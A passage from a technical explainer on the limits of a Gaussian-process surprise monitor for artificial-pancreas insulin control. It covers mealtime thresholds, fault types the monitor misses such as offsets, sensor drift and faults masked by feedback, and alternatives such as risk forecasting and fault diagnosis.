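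A threshold set on the reference policy could cause false alarms for a sound controller that merely differs from that policy. It is better to calibrate on the controller that will run, and to recalibrate whenever it is retuned. However, if the controller already performs badly during calibration, its poor performance becomes part of the baseline.

False alarms also add up across scores. A monitor that watches both stepwise and windowed surprise, each with a threshold set for one false alarm a week, can give two a week. To keep the total at one a week, each score needs a threshold set for one false alarm every two weeks.

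### A threshold that rises at mealtimes

Meals are probably the most frequent cause. In the simulations of Del Favero and colleagues, patients normally told the system how much carbohydrate they were about to eat. When a patient failed to announce a meal, the alarm for three flagged readings sounded in all 100 cases. When the patient reported a quarter less than the true amount, it sounded in 85 of 100. The false-alarm rate of 18.6% per block would explain only some of these alarms. The surprise monitor has no input for meals, so every meal is unannounced.

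Tosun and colleagues deal with misreported meals by raising the threshold for a short time. Let $s$ be the normal standard deviation of the prediction error. Without a meal, the error stays within $1.96\,s$ of zero 95% of the time, which is where the threshold of 3.84 comes from. Now suppose that the patient announces a meal but may misjudge its size by up to a known amount. From the model, the designer can calculate the largest shift $R(k)$ that this mistake could cause in the prediction error at reading $k$. The threshold for the squared standardised error becomes

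$$\tau(k)=\left(1.96+\frac{R(k)}{s}\right)^2.$$

If the meal shifts the error by less than $R(k)$, the noise has to be larger than usual to cross the threshold, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. When the shift equals $R(k)$, the rate falls to about 2.5%, because noise in the same direction as the shift can still cause an alarm but noise in the opposite direction almost never can.

In the simulation, the patient ate 75 grams of carbohydrate but reported 60, and the threshold allowed for a mistake of up to 20 grams. After seven readings, or half an hour, the program used the prediction errors to correct the meal size to 72 grams. It then recalculated its predictions and returned the threshold to 3.84.

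The monitor is less sensitive during that half-hour. The next table shows how much less sensitive it is to a sensor fault that shifts every error by three standard deviations, if the patient reported the meal correctly. For simplicity, the calculation treats $R$ as constant and the errors as independent.

| Allowance for the meal, $R/s$ | Threshold for $z^2$ | Detected in one reading | Detected in seven readings |
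|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 8.8 | 52% | 99% |
| 2 | 15.7 | 17% | 73% |
| 3 | 24.6 | 2.5% | 16% |

If the allowance is large, the monitor will probably miss this fault until the threshold comes down again. Tosun and colleagues accept that a small enough sensor error can go undetected during this period, and expect the monitor to detect it afterwards. The fault can also cancel the effect of a meal smaller than the patient announced. Glucose is then lower than predicted, but a sensor that reads too high makes the readings look normal, and the controller gives insulin for glucose that isn't there.

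The method needs accurate meal times and enough time between meals for each to be fully absorbed. The simulated day of Avila and Martínez meets neither condition, because the patient does not announce meals and sometimes eats again after two hours, when at least an eighth of the glucose from the previous meal is still in the gut. A surprise monitor would need either meal announcements or a program that recognises meals from the glucose curve. Such a program could misclassify a fault that raises glucose as a meal, and raise the threshold when the patient needs the alarm.

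With reliable meal times, a designer could calibrate two thresholds from fault-free data, one for readings soon after a meal and one for all other readings. This would suit stepwise surprise or the direct score better than windowed surprise. If the higher threshold applied for half an hour after each of the six simulated meals, it would be in use for three hours a day. A window of 20 changes would still contain readings from that half-hour for another two hours, so windowed surprise would need the higher threshold for 14.5 hours a day.

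## Faults the monitor misses

Surprise can stay low while the patient is in danger. The formulas may be unable to detect the fault, feedback may mask it, the monitor may use the same faulty sensor as the controller, or the reference model may already predict the harm. Avila and Martínez did not test for most of these cases, so the numerical examples here are calculations with invented inputs, not experimental results.

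### Constant offsets and reversed signs

Windowed surprise, the divergence computed from the last $W$ state changes, depends only on how much the changes within each window differ from one another. Suppose that the reference model predicts glucose changes of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 mmol/L over three steps, and the observed window contains −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3. Glucose should have risen by 0.3 mmol/L in 18 minutes, but it fell by 1.2. In both windows, successive changes differ by 0.1 and the first and last differ by 0.2. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, both windows therefore give the same kernel matrix:

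$$K_g=K_p=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.990&0.961\\0.990&1.1&0.990\\0.961&0.990&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two determinants cancel, the trace of $K_gK_p^{-1}$ is 3, and

$$S_{\text{win}}=-\tfrac32+\tfrac32=0 .$$

Adding any other constant to every observed change also leaves the score at zero, because the constant cancels in each difference. So does reversing every sign, because the kernel squares the differences. If glucose rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 mmol/L when it should fall by those amounts, windowed surprise is still zero. A window with a single change contains no differences, so it always scores zero.

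The formula gives zero only when the two covariance matrices are equal, but equal matrices do not mean that the loop is behaving as specified. The 2014 conference paper by Avila and Martinez accurately describes the formula as a measure of alignment between two kernels. In the journal paper, Avila and Martínez correctly state the condition for zero, but they conclude that a sequence meeting it has no surprise relative to its specification.

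An offset that begins suddenly raises windowed surprise for a while, because the window then contains changes from before and after the fault. The table assumes a window of 20 measured changes, a reference model that always predicts no change, and a fault that makes glucose fall from 7 mmol/L by 0.2 mmol/L at every step.

| Time since the fault began | Glucose (mmol/L) | Windowed surprise (nats) |
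|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6.8 | 0.10 |
| 30 minutes | 6.0 | 0.79 |
| 1 hour | 5.0 | 1.16 |
| 90 minutes | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| 2 hours | 3.0 | 0 |

Surprise returns to zero just as the patient's glucose reaches the lower limit of the normal range. In a real loop, glucose would fall less regularly and the reference predictions would change with its level, so the score would not return exactly to zero. But someone who saw the score falling might reasonably think the problem was over.

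Stepwise surprise can still detect the offset because it compares the two predicted means directly. If both models have a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L, a gap of 0.5 mmol/L between the means gives a surprise of 12.5 nats at every step once the observed model has learned the fall. This is a good reason to set an alarm on both measures, even though the windowed curve is smoother and easier to read.

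The method that supplied the windowed formula does not have this problem. *Generalized Twin Gaussian Processes using Sharma-Mittal Divergence* (Elhoseiny and Elgammal, 2014) shows that the method's matrices cover a fixed set of training examples as well as the new one, so moving the new output changes its similarity to the training outputs. The monitor's two windows contain no fixed examples, but a designer could add some. If both windows contain an artificial change of 0, a real change of −0.5 where the reference predicts 0 scores 0.53 nats instead of zero. Detecting reversed signs as well requires two different artificial changes, because reflection around a single point preserves every distance.

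Replacing the KL divergence would not help. The more general Sharma–Mittal divergences, which Elhoseiny and Elgammal use, also depend only on the two matrices when the distributions have mean zero, and are zero when the matrices match. The simplest remedy is to report the difference between the two windows' averages alongside windowed surprise. In the three-step example this difference is −0.5 mmol/L, and its sign shows the direction of the fault.

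### States that neither model knows

Stepwise surprise can miss faults that occur far from the training data, where a Gaussian process returns to its default prediction of no change. If the reference and observed models use the same kernel and neither has relevant data, their predictions have the same mean and variance, and surprise tends to zero. With $\gamma=0.5$, a distance of three units is far enough for this to happen, because the kernel value there is only 0.011.

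The next table shows how strongly Bayesian surprise depends on which model has relevant data. In each row, a fault makes glucose fall by 0.3 mmol/L per step when it should stay level. A model with relevant data predicts the change correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a model without such data predicts no change, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Models with relevant data | Stepwise surprise (nats) |
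|---|---|
| Both | 4.5 |
| Reference only | 1.8 |
| Observed only | 51.7 |
| Neither | 0 |

Dangerous states are the most likely to be missing from the reference model, because a good policy seldom visits them. Surprise in these states may stay at zero only briefly, since the monitor readily stores examples from unfamiliar states. Once the observed model has learned the new region, surprise rises to 51.7 nats, but a healthy loop there would still score 47.2 because the reference model lacks data.

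Insulin could cause the problem more often than glucose. With a proportional gain of 30, the faulty PID controller in the simulations sets the insulin dose to about 122 mU/min at a glucose level of 9, seven times the basal rate. If the kernel treats 1 mU/min as one unit of distance, that dose may be far from every example in both models, and both would then predict no change in glucose just after a large overdose. Surprise did rise when Avila and Martínez tested this gain, perhaps because the observed model soon gained examples at the new doses. A controller whose doses kept jumping to new values could delay that learning.

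If the two models' kernel settings differ, their defaults may no longer match. A different width $\gamma$ only changes how soon each model returns to its default. A different noise variance $\lambda$ or signal variance changes the default variance. The signal variance is a factor in many kernels, and Avila and Martínez fix it at 1. If the default standard deviation is 1 for the reference model and 0.5 for the observed model, surprise settles at 0.81 nats in unfamiliar states. It stays at that value whatever the loop is doing there, so it can't be used to detect a fault.

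A separate alarm on the reference model's variance would cover this gap. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes Gaussian processes as "distance-aware", meaning that their uncertainty can identify inputs far from the training data. In the earlier two-example regression, the variance was 0.19 at a glucose level of 8.5 and about 1 at a level of 4, so an alarm set at 0.5 would flag only the second state. The alarm would also flag harmless new situations, such as an unusually large meal, and it would miss every fault in familiar states because the variance does not depend on how glucose then changes.

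A monitor that scores measured changes directly still needs this alarm, because standardised errors, like those Penacho Riveiros and colleagues use, shrink where the model is very uncertain.

The system also has to respond when the monitor raises an alarm. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses a novelty detector to choose between two controllers for a particle accelerator. A neural network compresses measurements of the beam, and the detector calculates how far the result lies from familiar ones. A learned controller runs the accelerator until conditions become unfamiliar, for example because magnets have moved. The system then switches to extremum seeking, which adjusts the settings without a model. An artificial pancreas could fall back on a cautious fixed insulin rate and ordinary glucose alarms, although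 even a fixed rate can be dangerous if glucose is already low.

### Faults that feedback hides

A good controller compensates for a weak actuator, which makes the fault harder to detect. For example, if a partly blocked catheter delivers only 80% of each dose, the PID controller in the simulations has to command 20.8 mU/min to deliver its basal rate of 16.7. With its usual gain of 12, it does so once glucose is about 0.35 mmol/L above the target of 5.5. Glucose settles at around 5.9, well within the normal range, and the integral term slowly removes the remaining difference.

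A monitor that used glucose alone would have almost nothing to detect. The Gaussian-process monitor also receives the ordered insulin rate, so its inputs provide some evidence that 25% more insulin is having only the usual effect. The missing insulin is 0.025 units per six-minute step. If one unit eventually lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the reference model should predict a change about 0.075 mmol/L lower than the one that occurs. With standard deviations of 0.1, this gap adds 0.28 nats to stepwise surprise, an increase that normal fluctuations could easily hide. Because the gap is constant, it adds nothing to windowed surprise once the window is full.

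The fault still matters because it leaves the controller with less capacity to handle a large meal. Also, if the blockage clears, the patient suddenly gets 25% more insulin than needed, plus any that has built up behind the blockage.

Compensation can also be harmless. In the 2012 test with halved meals, surprise stayed steady, which Ávila and Martínez attributed to the system finding a new balance without any change in the control policy's behaviour. That is a good reason not to raise an alarm over smaller meals, but a loop with a weak pump can reach a new balance in the same way, so the monitor can miss that fault.

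Some controllers are designed to hide faults from the rest of the loop. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) uses an observer to estimate faults in a drone's actuators and sensors, then corrects the commands and measurements for them. If the estimates converge to the true faults, the effects disappear from the closed loop, and a surprise monitor that watches only the corrected loop would have little to detect. The fault estimates would still show the problem, so the alarm should use them. A rough equivalent for an insulin pump is to compare the insulin ordered each day with the amount the patient usually needs.

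### Sensor errors that mislead both controller and monitor

If a glucose sensor reads 2.5 mmol/L too high, a controller that holds the reading at 5.5 keeps the patient's actual glucose at 3.0. The monitor receives the same readings, so the loop appears well controlled. The monitor computes state changes by subtracting one reading from the next, which cancels a constant error except at the step when the fault begins. At that step, glucose appears to jump by 2.5 mmol/L. A rule that requires three high surprise values in a row could filter out that jump as a spike, and a sensor that was wrong from its first reading would not produce a jump.

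The true glucose level affects how the body responds, so the reference model's predictions may be slightly wrong. But the patient's insulin needs also vary, and with only one glucose sensor it would be hard to tell a constant sensor error from a change in those needs. Surprise rose in Avila and Martínez's calibration test, but the simulated error varied over time and therefore affected the changes between readings. The test does not show that the monitor would detect a constant error.

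Persistent errors have caused serious harm. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and that over an extended period these could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem (FOX 13, 2026). An earlier recall concerned falsely high readings, which can lead to severe hypoglycaemia. The American College of Physicians' *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024) mentions two reported injuries. These recalls show why a monitor should not depend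 entirely on the sensor that guides the treatment, although they did not test surprise monitoring.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden error. Suppose the sensor reads too high, and its error grows by 0.01 mmol/L at every step. Each observed change is then 0.01 above the reference prediction. With standard deviations of 0.1, this adds only 0.005 nats to stepwise surprise and nothing to windowed surprise. After one day the error is 2.4 mmol/L, and the controller is holding the patient at 3.1 while the sensor reads 5.5.

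Adding up the prediction errors would eventually reveal the drift, but if the errors are otherwise independent, the accumulated drift takes 900 steps, or almost four days, to exceed three standard deviations of the accumulated noise. A daily fingerstick test would probably reveal the drift much sooner, because it measures glucose independently of the sensor.

### Harm that the reference model predicts

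The monitor misses a fault in the reference policy if the running controller has the same fault. This could easily happen when both come from the same simulator and cost function. Suppose the cost function treats any glucose level above 3 mmol/L as acceptable, and the reference policy therefore lets glucose fall to 3.2 after dinner. A controller that does the same matches its specification, so the monitor does not flag it, even though 3.2 is below the 3.9 limit in the 2012 study.

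The monitor may miss harm even when the reference model predicts accurately. If glucose is at 3.2 and both models correctly predict a further fall of 0.4, surprise is zero, even though with a standard deviation of 0.1 there is a 98% chance that the next reading will be below 3.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, make this distinction explicit in a proposed framework for monitoring AI systems. They define risk as the expected amount of harm:

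$$R=\int L(\omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome and $L(\omega)$ is the harm it causes. Surprise in their framework is the negative log likelihood of the latest observation, which does not include $L$. They write that surprise is "not itself a risk label", because unexpected behaviour may be benign and harmful behaviour may be statistically unsurprising.

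In CENTRY, high surprise can prompt further investigation, and the rule for selecting interventions is trained partly to keep expected future surprise low. But which intervention it selects depends on separate estimates of the risks from the system's data, hardware and model, which CENTRY updates after every observation, surprising or not. These estimates could help with harmful behaviour that has come to be expected, but only if they are accurate. Someone still has to define harm for the application and supply evidence, such as audits or incident reports, that links behaviour to its causes.

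A much simpler but useful first step for the artificial pancreas would be to calculate the probability of a dangerously low or high glucose reading alongside surprise. The monitor could do this with the distribution it already predicts for the next reading. This would not correct a biased sensor, but it would stop the monitor from classifying a correctly predicted emergency as normal.

### Warnings that come too late

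In the simulated run where higher variability led to hypoglycaemia, surprise peaked only at the hypoglycaemic event. It had begun to rise earlier, so a low threshold might have given some warning. A threshold near the peak would have been crossed too late to be useful, because insulin acts slowly and stopping the pump then could not have prevented the event.

This timing makes sense because surprise measures how far present behaviour differs from the reference, and that difference may be largest when glucose is already far out of range. The monitor detects deviant behaviour but does not correct it, which Avila and Martínez list as a weakness, so waiting for someone to respond adds further delay.

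A monitor that predicts violations estimates the probability that the system will become unsafe within a given time. Suppose that glucose is at 5.0 mmol/L and the observed model predicts a fall of 0.2 at every step, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten steps, or one hour, the expected level is 3.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the chance of being below 3 is 50%. This forecast is the same whatever the reference model predicts, whereas stepwise surprise is 2 nats if the reference model predicts no change and zero if it predicts the same fall.

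Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, develop this kind of monitor for systems whose true state is hidden. In their example, an aircraft approaches a runway with traffic on it, and cameras give only uncertain positions for the vehicles. They use simulated runs to learn a model that gives each transition between states a range of possible probabilities. The monitor uses these ranges to calculate the highest possible risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps. For example, if the chance of hypoglycaemia in the next hour could be from 5% to 20%, it would report 20%.

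In their experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than monitors that learned directly from the same amount of data without a model of the system. The cautious estimate would suit an artificial pancreas because a missed overdose can be fatal, but it would also produce more false alarms. It does not solve the problem of a faulty sensor. Skurka and colleagues point out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk because it receives only observations, not the true state. Their model would have to include the possibility of a sensor fault for the monitor to account for one.

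A different check would compare sensor readings with a glucose curve predicted for the whole day, using the Clarke error grid as Avila and Martínez adapted it in 2013. A small constant error in each state change accumulates along the curve until it becomes visible. But the check is slow, and a biased sensor in a well-controlled loop could still produce readings close to the predicted curve.

Fault diagnosis can identify a likely cause, which neither surprise nor a risk forecast can do. *A hybrid automata approach for monitoring the patient in the loop* uses a bank of Kalman filters as observers and calculates bounds on the prediction errors that uncertainty alone could explain. It then interprets the pattern of errors outside these bounds with a hybrid automaton, which represents the patient's possible conditions and the transitions between them. The tests reported so far are all simulated.

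Diagnosis can also estimate how large a fault is. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a paper on power-grid equipment, describes a conventional design in which Kalman filters or similar estimators estimate the fault's size and the controller then adjusts its actions. With an insulin pump, the correct adjustment depends on the cause. The controller should order more insulin if the pump delivers too little, but less if the glucose sensor reads too high. Surprise can rise in either case, and it doesn't indicate which response is safe.

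Diagnosis requires designers to anticipate each fault and model how it would look. An unexpected fault may match none of the models, or match the wrong one and lead to a harmful correction. A surprise monitor does not need a list of faults, so it could still flag some that a diagnostic system was not designed to recognise.
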